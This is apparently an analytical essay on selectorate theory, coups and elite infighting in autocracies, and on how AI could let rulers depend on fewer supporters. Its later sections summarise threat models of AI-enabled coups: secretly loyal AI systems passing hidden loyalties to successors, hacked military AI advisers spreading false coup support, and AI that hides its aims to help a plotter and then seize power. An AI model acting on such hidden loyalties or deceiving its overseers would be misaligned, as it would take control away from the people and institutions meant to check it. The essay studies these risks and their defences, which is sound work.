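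The comparison also depends on how scholars classify regimes. Geddes and colleagues call a regime "military" only if other officers can restrain the leader. They classify a general who rules alone as a personalist dictator, and one sign they look for is whether he has killed or jailed fellow officers. Their military category therefore includes only regimes whose officers could still remove the leader, which must raise the rate at which such leaders fall. *Credible Power Sharing* counts a regime as military when an active officer heads it, so a general who retires and founds a party may seem to have changed the regime without giving up any power. In its data, more than half of the yearly changes from military rule led to party regimes.

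Geddes and colleagues have a more basic objection to describing regimes by W and S. A collegial junta and a one-man dictatorship can have the same formal institutions and the same relative sizes of coalition and selectorate, yet differ in whether anyone can say no to the leader. They classify regimes by the interests represented in the ruling group and its ability to constrain the leader. They also say the original theory could not explain regime change because it treated institutions as fixed, although Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's later work has addressed this.

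Whether the group survives its leader's fall matters for the fragmentation argument. If every regime failure also cost the leader his post, the rates above imply that between 65 and 81 percent of removals in military regimes ended the regime, compared with about 40 percent in monarchies. A junta can evidently depose its president and stay in power, but this is not the usual outcome, and a royal family more often survives the loss of a king.

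Party regimes can replace their leaders on schedule. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party changed presidents every six years and ruled for about 70 years. The regular turnover gave ambitious politicians a reason to wait instead of plotting against the president. A count of leaders' years in office would make the regime look unstable, and *Credible Power Sharing* criticises *The Logic of Political Survival* for using such counts.

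The article's explanation of party regimes differs from the loyalty norm. A dictator has little reason to reward a supporter who is too weak to threaten him, so supporters have a reason to build up the means to rebel. A party can solve this problem if it controls promotions and members expect it to outlast the leader. If a member has an even chance each year of holding an office worth one unit and a discount factor of 0.9, his expected future in the party is worth 4.5 units. If the value of the offices rises by 5 percent a year, it is worth 8.2, so a career ladder nearly doubles what he would lose by rebelling. Insiders in the selectorate model stay because a rival's promise is unreliable, whereas party members stay because the party has made the regime's own promise reliable. Their loyalty doesn't depend on the number of possible replacements.

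Leaders' fates after losing power also differ by regime type. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed immediately after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Royal families seldom arrested or killed a relative they had deposed. The finding fits Shih and colleagues' argument that power struggles are less dangerous when the loser can expect a tolerable life. It could also mean that regimes with few violent struggles have less reason to punish the losers.

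### How long ministers keep their posts

These figures don't show whether loyal insiders kept their places. In the 2002 model they always do, which is why they accept modest pay. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, tested something close to this assumption. They used yearbooks of government members to record every minister in 15 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004, then calculated how likely a minister was to lose his post in the next year, given how many years he had already served.

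A leader's risk of losing office fell from about 17 percent in the first year to about half that after ten years, while a minister's risk of dismissal by the same leader typically rose by about 50 percent between his first and fifth years. In most countries the minister's risk kept rising after that, but in some it eventually fell. Francois and colleagues know of almost no other kind of job in which the risk of dismissal rises with experience.

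If some leaders are weak and others strong, the weak ones fall first, so the average risk among the remaining leaders declines even if no leader has become safer. The drop from 17 percent may partly reflect this. The ministers' result is more convincing because this sorting would hide a rising risk. Francois and colleagues also estimated the risk separately for each country, so differences between countries could not distort the pattern.

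They explain the pattern by the threat that ministers pose. A new minister lacks the connections to organise a coup, but he gains more every year, and faster in a senior ministry such as defence or finance. The leader dismisses him once he has enough connections to act, unless by then he would rather keep his post. He may prefer a fairly safe post to leading a fragile new regime. A minister who would still want to rebel at some later date knows that the leader will remove him as soon as he can stage a coup, and would strike earlier if he could, so only ministers who have no future reason to rebel are safe.

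Suppose that each year a minister gains, on average, an eighth of the connections he needs, and has a 10 percent chance of leaving for unrelated reasons, such as ill health. Francois and colleagues use that 10 percent figure for nearly all the countries. By their formulas, his risk of losing his post is 10 percent in the first year, 15 percent in the fifth and 28 percent in the eighth. If he becomes safe in the ninth, it drops back to 10 percent.

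The learning model by Melnick and colleagues predicts that insiders are most at risk at the start. African ministers instead became less safe for at least five years, which suggests that leaders were removing people because of what they had become able to do. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the same research to support their claim that established leaders have already reshuffled their supporters and that those who remain can expect steady rewards. The evidence supports this claim for ministers who outlast the dangerous period in countries where the risk eventually falls, but not for a minister in his fourth or fifth year, who may be working for a very secure leader.

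Congo under Mobutu is the extreme case. Francois and colleagues had to assume that ministers there had a 35 percent yearly chance of losing their posts for reasons unconnected with their growing power, a rate that would remove half of any group of ministers in less than two years. The simplified loyalty condition implies that such insecure insiders would cost their leader about 42 percent of revenue, compared with 10 percent if their places were safe. Mobutu nevertheless ruled for 32 years, perhaps partly because dismissal was often temporary. His foreign minister Nguza Karl-i-Bond was sentenced to death for treason in 1977 but was prime minister by 1980. A dismissed minister who hopes to return has some reason to stay loyal, which the 2002 model leaves out.

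Ruling parties may make ministers' careers more predictable. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* argues that such parties need to keep power-sharing with ministers credible, so their reshuffles follow a more distinct pattern over time. A minister who knows when the next reshuffle is due can plan around it, and has less reason to listen to a rival to the ruler than one who could lose his job at any moment.

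Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, studies how autocrats treat their elites. He uses WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members covering most of the world, which he built with Stuart Bramwell. He finds that the ruling elite suffers when a coup attempt fails, and that a severe recession endangers autocrats only if a strong elite or an organised civil society constrains them. The second finding suggests that some leaders survive crises because nobody around them is strong enough to remove them, whereas selectorate theorists attribute survival in a crisis to the leader's surplus.

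Cabinet members are an imperfect stand-in for a winning coalition. A minister of sport may be appointed to please a region, while the commander of the presidential guard, whose desertion could end the regime, may not sit in the cabinet. Francois and colleagues found that the risk of dismissal rises more steeply and falls sooner for senior ministers than for junior ones. The same pattern should hold for commanders if leaders treat them like senior ministers, but it may not, because an officer, unlike a finance minister, can use his troops to resist dismissal.

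### Three ruling groups

Three historical groups with selectorates of different sizes show how these risks develop over time. Hand-picked cases cannot establish how often small groups break up, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can find a group that lasted or one that broke up for any size of selectorate. The groups also differ in much besides selectorate size, including their century, wealth and armies. They are more useful for checking whether events unfolded as a model describes.

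*The Logic of Political Survival* cites Mamluk Egypt as an example. From 1250 to 1517, the country was governed by soldiers whom earlier rulers had bought abroad as slaves, trained and freed. The selectorate was small because membership depended on this background. The soldiers' own sons were mostly excluded from the military elite, although some sons of sultans took the throne, often as figureheads. Close to fifty sultans ruled in 267 years, averaging between five and six years each. Sultans were insecure, as the theory predicts for a small selectorate. But al-Nasir Muhammad's third reign lasted 31 years and Qaitbay's lasted 28 under much the same system, so the size of the selectorate cannot have been the only influence.

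The Mamluks also knew far more about a challenger's preferences than the 2002 model allows. Soldiers who had trained in the same master's household felt bound to one another, and a new sultan usually promoted men from his own. An emir from the challenger's household could be fairly sure of a place if he won, and one from another household could expect little, so neither man's chance was W/S. By the loyalty condition, a sitting sultan would have had to pay the challenger's old comrades a great deal to keep them. Rulers and factions fell repeatedly, but the Mamluks as a group held Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it.

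Ethiopia's Derg began in 1974 with about 120 soldiers sent to the capital to represent their military units. They deposed Emperor Haile Selassie that September. In November their chairman, General Aman Andom, died in a battle with troops sent to arrest him. Mengistu Haile Mariam and his allies killed the next chairman, Teferi Bante, in February 1977, and executed the vice-chairman, Atnafu Abate, that November. Zeilberger notes that the losers of these struggles were often imprisoned or killed. Mengistu then ruled until rebels drove him out in 1991.

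The Derg's first three years closely fit the fragmentation argument, because a small group with concentrated power killed its own leaders one after another. But when the group split, its power went to one member, Mengistu, rather than dispersing, and he kept it for another 14 years. Selectorate theory can explain his long rule, since he depended on fewer people than the council had and could replace them from the whole army. Svolik's model explains it equally well, since by 1977 Mengistu had killed the colleagues who might have stopped him. Selectorate theory is less able to explain the killings, which the 2002 model leaves out.

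Senior officials in the Chinese Communist Party have been much safer under some leaders than under others. Their safety should have changed little if it depended only on the size of the selectorate, because the party has tens of millions of members and a leadership of a few dozen, which gives every senior official a vast number of possible replacements. Mao purged much of the leadership during the Cultural Revolution, from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Hu Jintao, in Zeilberger's account, left the party largely intact during his decade in power. Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption then led to the indictment and imprisonment of numerous top officials. Vietnam's ruling party has likewise had long stable periods interrupted by occasional crackdowns.

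A large selectorate makes it easy for a leader to replace her insiders, but she still decides whether to replace them. The 2002 model assumes that she will not, and the Chinese record suggests that this depends on the leader and her colleagues. Mao's purges did not shorten his rule, which lasted until he died in 1976. Hu's colleagues were the safest of the three leaders', and he handed over the party leadership on schedule in 2012, after ten years. Secure insiders may have been one reason he left on time, since officials who do not fear a purge can more easily hold a leader to the rules.

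## Which forms of the fragmentation argument the theory answers

Records show that rulers and their insiders often remove one another from power, but a few people often still control the country afterward. Such removals are not enough to establish the fragmentation argument, which claims that the few will lose their power.

### Who has made the argument

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) describe a popular view, which Tullock argued forcefully in 1987, that nondemocratic regimes quickly turn into one-man rule because they lack institutions that secure consensus and settle succession. In Tullock's words, "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man". Tullock and Geddes both expect small groups to break up, but Geddes's quarrelling generals sometimes go back to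 barracks and leave government to civilians.

The question has come up again among people who worry that AI could help a small group seize a country. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, answers the main arguments against working on the problem. Infighting among the powerful is not one of them, and the closest is that power might stay distributed because those who have some will defend it against newcomers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, mentions infighting in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She expects that struggles inside an organisation could put one faction above the others and leave power very concentrated.

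None of these writers sets out the fragmentation argument in full. The following premises are a reconstruction:

1. Each member of the group would like a larger share of power or wealth than he has.
2. Nobody outside the group can enforce an agreement among the members.
3. Sooner or later, some member or faction can expect to gain by moving against the others.
4. The resulting conflict takes control away from the group and gives other people a share in it.

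Selectorate theory accepts the first two premises. It disputes the third, at least for insiders who consider deserting to a rival, and has little to do with the fourth. A group can also break up when an insider removes the leader, when the leader removes insiders, or when partners of equal standing fall out before anyone leads them.

### Deserting to a rival

The loyalty norm answers the argument that a small group must break up because outsiders can always bribe its members. Where replacements are plentiful, a leader can keep an insider cheaply unless the insider has special reason to trust the rival. The argument is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

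The answer depends on what insiders expect of one another. Since a single desertion removes the leader in the 2002 game, an insider who stays while a colleague leaves loses his income along with her. Suppose he believes that there is a chance q that some colleague will desert in this round. With private goods only and W/S near zero, the simplified loyalty condition then gives the share of revenue that the leader must spend as

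1/(1−q) − δ.

At δ = 0.9, the share is the familiar 10 percent if q is zero and 21 percent if q is one in ten. Once q passes 47 percent, no payment she can afford will keep him. The 2002 article avoids the problem by looking for an equilibrium in which insiders correctly expect their colleagues to stay.

A very small coalition has an advantage when insiders fear that their colleagues will panic. Suppose every insider thinks each of his colleagues has a 1 percent chance of panicking. In a coalition of twelve, he has eleven colleagues to worry about, and the leader must spend 22 percent of revenue. In a coalition of three, he has two, and she must spend 12 percent. A leader could protect herself by keeping a few spare insiders, but she would have to pay them.

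Expectations of this kind matter a great deal in real coups, according to Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, summarises it in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about risks from AI. Soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. People may obey a government they hate because they expect everyone else to obey. A plotter has to change that expectation, so he captures the radio station and announces that the generals are already with him. If nobody contradicts him, that claim and his later ones become more believable.

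### Taking the leader's place

The 2002 game does not let an insider become leader, but the low takeover thresholds calculated earlier suggest that insiders may even be tempted to try when the leader can buy their loyalty cheaply. Selectorate theorists can reply that a plotter needs his colleagues' help, and that they have no more reason to trust him than to trust an outsider.

Singh's account weakens this reply. A plotter does not have to promise his colleagues a lasting place if he can convince them that the leader has already lost. By the formula above, an insider who thinks she will probably fall will leave her for a single payment, and he may well do so without payment if he fears punishment. Davidson describes a plotter gathering the senior officers and telling them that they have all agreed to a coup, when in fact some have agreed and others have been vague. When nobody objects, each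 officer takes the others' silence for consent.

A minority can win in this way. Davidson imagines a plotter who commands a tenth of an army and seizes the main buildings while the other officers are unsure of one another. Even if two-thirds of the army prefer the old government, they may not find that out in time. If they had all known it, the plotter would have had no chance. The mechanism also protects a leader as long as each of her insiders believes that the others support her. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary chief whose march on Moscow came up in the same conversation, turned back before he reached the city.

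Coups tend to be short because officers side with the likely winner, who then takes over an army and a state that still work. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni note in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* that many military dictatorships began with a coup against a regime that was already undemocratic. Selectorate theory's basic model misses this real disloyalty among insiders, but these coups do not benefit the public.

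### Dropping the insiders

Purges are also missing from the 2002 game, where the leader keeps the same insiders forever. A leader who purges her group usually comes out stronger, although the purge can look like good evidence for the fragmentation argument because a founding group may lose most of its members in a few years. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, part of a study of dictators who gather power into their own hands after failed coups, notes that purges are known to follow such attempts, and so checks that purges alone do not produce the study's results. The other signs of personal rule it counts include a dictator's control of the security apparatus and high appointments, the creation of a paramilitary force, and promotion by loyalty alone. A failed attempt to divide the leadership can therefore leave one person with more power.

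Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests an extreme case of this process, in which a coup leader who at first depended on human supporters could later replace all of them, including the closest, with loyal AI systems. Everyone in the group except the leader would then have lost power, and no outsider would have gained any.

The better objection concerns the period before the seizure. People who expect a leader to discard them once she has won have little reason to help her win. The 2002 game reduces this problem by assuming that a successful challenger pays what she promised in her first round. If her supporters saw only an even chance of receiving that payment, its expected value would halve, and the current ruler could keep them by offering half as much. A group whose members see that they are disposable may therefore never form.

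The historical record gives some reason to doubt the objection, because many people helped install rulers who later killed them. Each may have believed he was a favourite, since every leader has reason to tell his supporters that they are. The objection should have more force where supporters know in advance that the leader will soon be able to do without them.

### Partners without a leader

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 game, a leader is already in office, and her whole advantage comes from everybody knowing who her natural supporters are. A dozen officers just after a coup, or a handful of executives who have jointly gained control of a powerful technology, may have no such leader among them. If two of them compete for the support of the rest, the loyalty norm favours neither, because neither can promise a safer place in the coalition than the other. Each must therefore offer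 everything he would have available to spend.

They might still do better to fight over power than to share it. Suppose N partners divide the revenue R equally in every round. With δ at 0.9, each partner's share is worth 10R/N in total. A partner who makes himself leader hands out the whole treasury in his first round, as a new ruler does in the 2002 game. With a very large selectorate, he then keeps 90 percent of revenue in every later round, which is worth 8.1R. If he loses only his share when an attempt fails, he gains by trying when his chance of success is above 10/(8.1N), or about 1.23/N.

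Partners with equal chances would each win with probability 1/N, which is too low to justify a fight. With twelve partners, each has an 8.3 percent chance and would need 10.3 percent. They prefer to share because a leader has to pay supporters and a partnership does not. But a partner who thinks he is about a quarter more likely to win than average has reason to fight, and overconfidence could easily lead him to think so.

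Suspicion has a similar effect. If each partner believes there is a 2.6 percent chance in any round that another will seize power and shut him out, the peaceful arrangement is worth no more to him than a fight at equal odds. This holds for any number of partners. The 80,000 Hours article describes the same danger on a larger scale as a "scramble for power", in which people who think everyone else is trying to consolidate power try to do so first. Where losers die, a partner who strikes risks his life at once, so the group could tolerate a much higher perceived chance of a seizure than 2.6 percent.

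The figure also leaves out the benefit of being in charge, which the 2002 model counts separately from the money the leader keeps. Partners who each want to rule are harder to hold together than partners who want to be rich. If they valued the top post at 19 percent of revenue per round or more, equal odds would be enough to start a fight, even without suspicion.

Selectorate theory does not answer this form of the argument, because it starts with a leader already in place, but there are other replies. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, three partners can hold together because any two who eliminated the third would then turn on each other. Hadshar, in the interview with Qureshi, raises the possibility that AI systems could enforce deals between powerful parties for ever, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible. Such enforcement would remove the second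 premise of the fragmentation argument, but the partners would have to trust the system, and whoever built or maintains it, more than they trust one another.

### The first years

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors themselves expect a new autocrat's coalition to be unstable at first, so the fragmentation argument could apply for some years after any seizure of power. If the risk of losing office that Francois and colleagues estimated for African leaders declined steadily over their first ten years, 56 percent of them would lose office within five years, and 42 percent of the rest would lose it in the next five.

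New rulers are therefore vulnerable for a long time, and many fall early. Mobutu and Castro survived this period, so their long reigns don't show that small groups are durable. The theory's claim that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate concerns the size of a leader's advantage once he has it. It is little guide to the odds facing a dozen people who have just taken over.

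The same instability makes leadership less attractive to the others. In the calculation for equal partners, the new leader paid out everything for only one round. If he had to do so for five rounds before his insiders felt safe with him, the post would be worth 5.3R instead of 8.1R. One of twelve partners would then need a 15.7 percent chance of success, nearly twice his chance at equal odds. Partners who understand how precarious a new ruler's position is may put off the fight, and if they delay long enough, they may develop rules that make it unnecessary. The Derg's first three years show that neither outcome is certain.

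### Infighting and the spread of power

In selectorate theory, infighting changes who belongs to the winning coalition, but power spreads to more people only if W, the coalition's size, grows. The four ways of breaking up differ less in whether W grows than one might expect.

| How the group breaks up | Who rules afterwards | Supporters the ruler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders desert to a rival | the rival | about as many as before |
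| An insider removes the leader | the insider | about as many as before |
| The leader removes insiders | the leader | as many or fewer |
| Equal partners split | one partner, or several in separate territories | few, in each territory |

The last row has precedents of both kinds. Octavian, Antony and Lepidus shared control of the Roman world from 43 BC. Octavian pushed Lepidus aside in 36 BC, defeated Antony five years later, and then ruled alone. Alexander the Great's generals fought over his empire for some forty years and ended with separate kingdoms, whose subjects had no more say than they had under Alexander. Two ancient examples prove little about how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that rulers can divide power among themselves without giving their subjects more.

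A defender of the fragmentation argument can reply that each fight also gives outsiders an opportunity. Rival factions may look for allies beyond the group, and soldiers who doubt their commanders may refuse to fire on a crowd. Geddes and colleagues counted fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies as leading to democracy. If the chances were independent, three changes in succession could still give a nearly 58 percent chance of at least one transition to democracy. This overstates the effect of infighting, because the count includes leaders whom mass protest removed. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a leader's departure, on average, liberalises the most closed regimes, so the reply deserves some weight.

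Selectorate theory suggests why outsiders' gains are so often temporary. A faction that recruits outsiders to win a fight has as little reason to keep them afterwards as a challenger has to keep the people who install him. Where the winner has many people to choose from, outsiders can therefore expect little from a split among their rulers, unless they gain something the winner cannot easily take back, such as arms, an independent organisation or a vote he has to count.

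Outsiders have the most leverage when the rulers cannot govern without them. In his AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. The soldiers belonged to that society and needed the rest of it to keep the country running. Quarrels within the junta may have hastened its end, but Davidson attributes the handover to the public's refusal to cooperate.

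Foreign rivals can also end a regime that holds together. When Qureshi pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both eventually fell, Hadshar replied that other powers had conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. If a small ruling group had no foreign rivals and did not need the public, its members could quarrel as much as those of any junta on record, and their quarrels would decide only which of them ruled.

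## How AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs

Every ruler so far has needed many people to fight, keep order, run offices and pay taxes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings. Members of that coalition can abandon or overthrow their leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that totalitarian states need people at least to staff their security services. Both papers warn that AI could take over this work. Rulers would then have less reason to care what the people who now do it want.

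Most of those people are not insiders in selectorate theory's sense. A leader won't fall because one conscript or tax clerk refuses to work, but may fall if thousands refuse together. Replacing a general with an AI system would remove an insider and make W smaller, while replacing the soldiers under the general would leave W unchanged but weaken the public's power to obstruct the regime.

Replacing only the soldiers might even put the ruler in more danger, because automation protects her from her officers only if the machines obey her. Suppose a guard commander can take power only if five colonels follow him, and each would do so with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All five would follow him 7.8 percent of the time. In the earlier example of twelve insiders and a severe punishment for failure, an insider needed a 9.3 percent chance of success to be tempted, so this commander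 would stay loyal. If machines that obeyed him replaced the colonels and their troops, his chance of success could be far higher.

### Soldiers and police

To replace soldiers, AI would have to control machines that can occupy buildings, hold streets and kill people, and that obey orders human soldiers might refuse. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes soldiers' and officials' reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A ruler could escape this check without automating a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Rulers have looked for less hesitant enforcers before. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

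Rulers may also have extended the vote because doing so made it easier to raise the mass armies they needed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) includes this idea in its review of research on why rulers gave up power to the public. This explanation would account for the many European suffrage laws passed around major wars. An army of machines would remove that reason for concessions.

So far, though, AI mostly assists human forces. Von Knebel says automated weapons are already in use in Gaza and cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli AI system. But Lavender recommends people as targets and human forces carry out the attacks, so it does the work of intelligence analysts more than that of soldiers. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another online essay, cites the Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which set out to field several thousand autonomous systems. That is a small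 number compared with the million or more people in the US armed forces. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for military personnel but not to replace them entirely in the near term.

Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. Keeping one robot at each of a thousand posts around the clock for a year would cost about 158 million dollars at the higher rate and less than 9 million at the lower one. But these figures apply only once robots can do everything a guard does, which Forethought concedes will take significant technical progress.

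AI already does some police work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. Such systems can find or flag people, but officers still have to make the arrests, so a police force can still protect a crowd by refusing to act.

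Better weapons might also reach the ruler's opponents. Von Knebel discusses a forecast that armed groups outside the state will have fully autonomous weapons within two decades, which would give rulers a new reason to appease the public. But he also notes that Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi.

### Officials and informers

To replace officials, AI systems would have to apply rules, handle cases and process information. A ruler would also want them not to delay, refuse or leak, as human officials sometimes do. Forethought argues that governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, so cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. It worries especially about bodies meant to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. Von Knebel adds that AI could help a central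 government process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

Officials may lose their influence before they lose their jobs, because a clerk who approves whatever an AI system recommends no longer decides anything. Sania and colleagues found that people using the AI systems they studied often complied so poorly with oversight rules that human supervision had no effect. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in systems from both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Their study relies on public documents about partly secret systems, so it can show that this happens but not how often.

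Of all these roles, AI has probably come closest to replacing the informer. The number of informers and analysts used to limit how many people a state could watch. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a Carnegie Endowment count of at least 75 countries out of 176 using AI surveillance by 2019. It also reports that facial recognition software became about twenty times better at finding matching photographs between 2014 and 2018. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a population.

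It is less clear whether this keeps rulers in power. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues report that autocracies are spending more on AI and that other researchers have linked its deployment to less social unrest. But governments with strong police forces may both buy more AI and face fewer protests, so the correlation does not show that AI reduced unrest. Félix and colleagues also say that the field lacks a theory explaining these findings.

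These systems monitor the public or an enemy population, not the ruler's ministers. Cameras that recognise faces in a crowd cannot detect what a minister says in private. To replace informers inside the palace, AI would have to listen to private conversations and judge which complaints are serious, and there is no evidence of it doing that in any of the six deployments.

### Taxpayers

AI could replace taxpayers only if it produced most of a country's wealth with few workers and the government owned that wealth or could tax it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a country with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state relies on oil income, and argues that these states have little incentive to look after their people. Forethought makes a similar comparison, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results for governments with oil income or foreign aid give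 it some support.

The public need not end up poor, however. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, although *Position* claims that most people in all three of its oil states do. Von Knebel expects that rulers who no longer need workers might still provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, and suggests that such regimes could be the most stable autocracies because the public would support them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country starts with probably matter too.

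Von Knebel also asks whether computing power is as hard to move abroad as oil. A government can take less from owners who can move their wealth to another country. A data centre is almost as hard to move as an oil field, but a company can build its next one abroad. How much a ruler could take from the AI industry would therefore depend on whether companies could build elsewhere.

Workers still produce most of the revenue of most states. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that AI investment contributes to American growth, but says this does not show that workers have become economically irrelevant. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI's effects could differ from those of earlier automation, but acknowledges that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

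### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's study describes in detail how a few people, or even one, might use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors, each of which would remove a different obstacle that a plotter faces in this reference's models.

AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, armed forces facing a rival power buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether the law or his orders should come first. He could then use them for a coup. A ruler with such an army would lose little if a general deserted, because the general could take no troops with him.

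AI systems might also have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including ones that armed forces use. In the 2002 game, a challenger has to win over at least one of the leader's insiders, but a challenger who secretly controlled the armed forces' AI systems could overthrow the leader even if all her insiders stayed loyal.

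Finally, a few people with exclusive access to the most powerful systems might be able to plan a coup, hack military networks or design weapons without a large staff who might object or report them. When Forethought published the study in April 2025, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test for AI models, and Forethought expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. In another scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use and send every commander the message that the coup already has broad support, an impression that Singh's plotters needed a radio station to create.

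Forethought says all three factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It thinks companies could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030, but only if the systems are as efficient as the human brain. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims until they could act on them, though the deception was basic and easy to detect. The study predates the models of 2026, so the gap between existing AI and what the three factors require has probably narrowed, but the coups in the study are still hypothetical.

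### New elites

AI may help a ruler replace her supporters before it lets her rule without them. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his book on repression, Kaire (2026) explains that economic change can threaten a dictator's established allies by enriching outsiders who may later push their way into power. If these allies are strong enough to stage a coup, the dictator often reassures them by repressing the outsiders. But a new source of wealth can also weaken the old elite by providing new allies who owe their success to the leader.

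Kaire sees China as the most relevant case. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees AI, and the state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the sector's new elite depends on Xi personally, it could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with established officials. Kaire adds that nobody knows yet how much this is happening.

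In selectorate terms, this would change who belongs to the coalition without making it smaller. It would also do little to strengthen the loyalty norm, since Xi could already replace any official from among tens of millions of party members. Xi would instead benefit from having a different kind of replacement available. Entrepreneurs who expect to lose everything under another leader have more reason to defend him than officials whose careers began before his. But they may also have skills he can't easily find elsewhere, in which case he would come to depend on them.

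### Selectorate theory by name

The longer studies of AI and political power reach conclusions close to those of selectorate theory without using it. Forethought cites Svolik's book on authoritarian rule and Singh's on coups, while von Knebel relies on research into democratisation by Acemoglu, Robinson and others. Neither cites any work by Bueno de Mesquita. Félix and colleagues build partly on Tullock's writing about revolutions.

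The theory also appears in more casual writing. *Does AI Make Totalitarianism More Likely?*, an online essay, cites it in one line, alongside the resource curse, as a reason to expect authoritarianism when wealth no longer depends on human labour. That line blurs the theory's distinction between people who produce revenue and people who keep the leader in office. A dictator can tax millions of workers and still need the support of only a dozen generals. *political economy semmelweiss*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends having a chatbot apply the theory, along with geopolitical realism and forecasts about robots, to the next 10 to 20 years. The chatbot's answer would depend on its assumptions about the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate, which are the hard part of the question.

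### The people who keep the machines running

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. They would also create new dependencies on chips, electricity and engineers. Under selectorate theory, the people who provide these belong to the winning coalition if the leader would fall without their backing. An engineer who can switch off an automated palace guard could bring her down in an hour, while a chip manufacturer that stopped deliveries would weaken her over several years, which might give her time to find another supplier.

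The number of possible replacements also matters. If only thirty engineers in the country can maintain the ruler's AI systems and she needs twelve of them, their loyalty costs her as much as that of the twelve officers drawn from thirty. A foreign chip manufacturer is even harder to control, since the ruler cannot imprison or replace its managers. AI could thus shrink the effective selectorate along with the coalition. The ruler would escape this problem only if AI systems could also do the engineers' work.

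*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests that control over the computing and supply chain on which AI depends could remain valuable for a long time. In its model, a small elite with this control stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not share the elite's aims. The rest of the population lacks this leverage. If the ruler controls these inputs, she has the advantage, but if her suppliers do, she has to keep them happy.

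Automated states may also be easier to sabotage. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that rulers may find mass protests easy to ignore, while single hackers can still disrupt large systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, partly because foreign governments and other attackers can reach them remotely and at scale. This weakness differs from dependence on supporters, because a hacker can damage a regime without being able to form a new one, and a ruler who can catch him has no reason to share power with him.

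### Whether AI systems obey

The argument that AI could replace supporters assumes that AI systems do what the ruler tells them, which developers cannot yet guarantee. Forethought notes that it is still hard to stop people from deliberately getting AI systems to break their rules, so a ruler's enemies might be able to make her own systems act against her.

A dictator might accept some errors in an AI system that writes propaganda or sorts tax returns. She would need much greater reliability from one that guards her palace, where a single failure could kill her. Human insiders are unreliable too, but they seldom all fail at once, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share a fault and fail together.

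Forethought argues that disobedience by AI systems would not necessarily prevent a coup. People are less likely to use systems that are obviously unreliable, but a system that hid its own aims could help a plotter seize power and then take it from him. An AI system might also refuse a ruler's orders because its developers intended it to. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. For military systems, it proposes requiring several officials to approve large operations and having different companies supply the machines. Such rules would in effect set a minimum size for the coalition needed to control the army, as long as the ruler could not change them.

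### Watching the insiders

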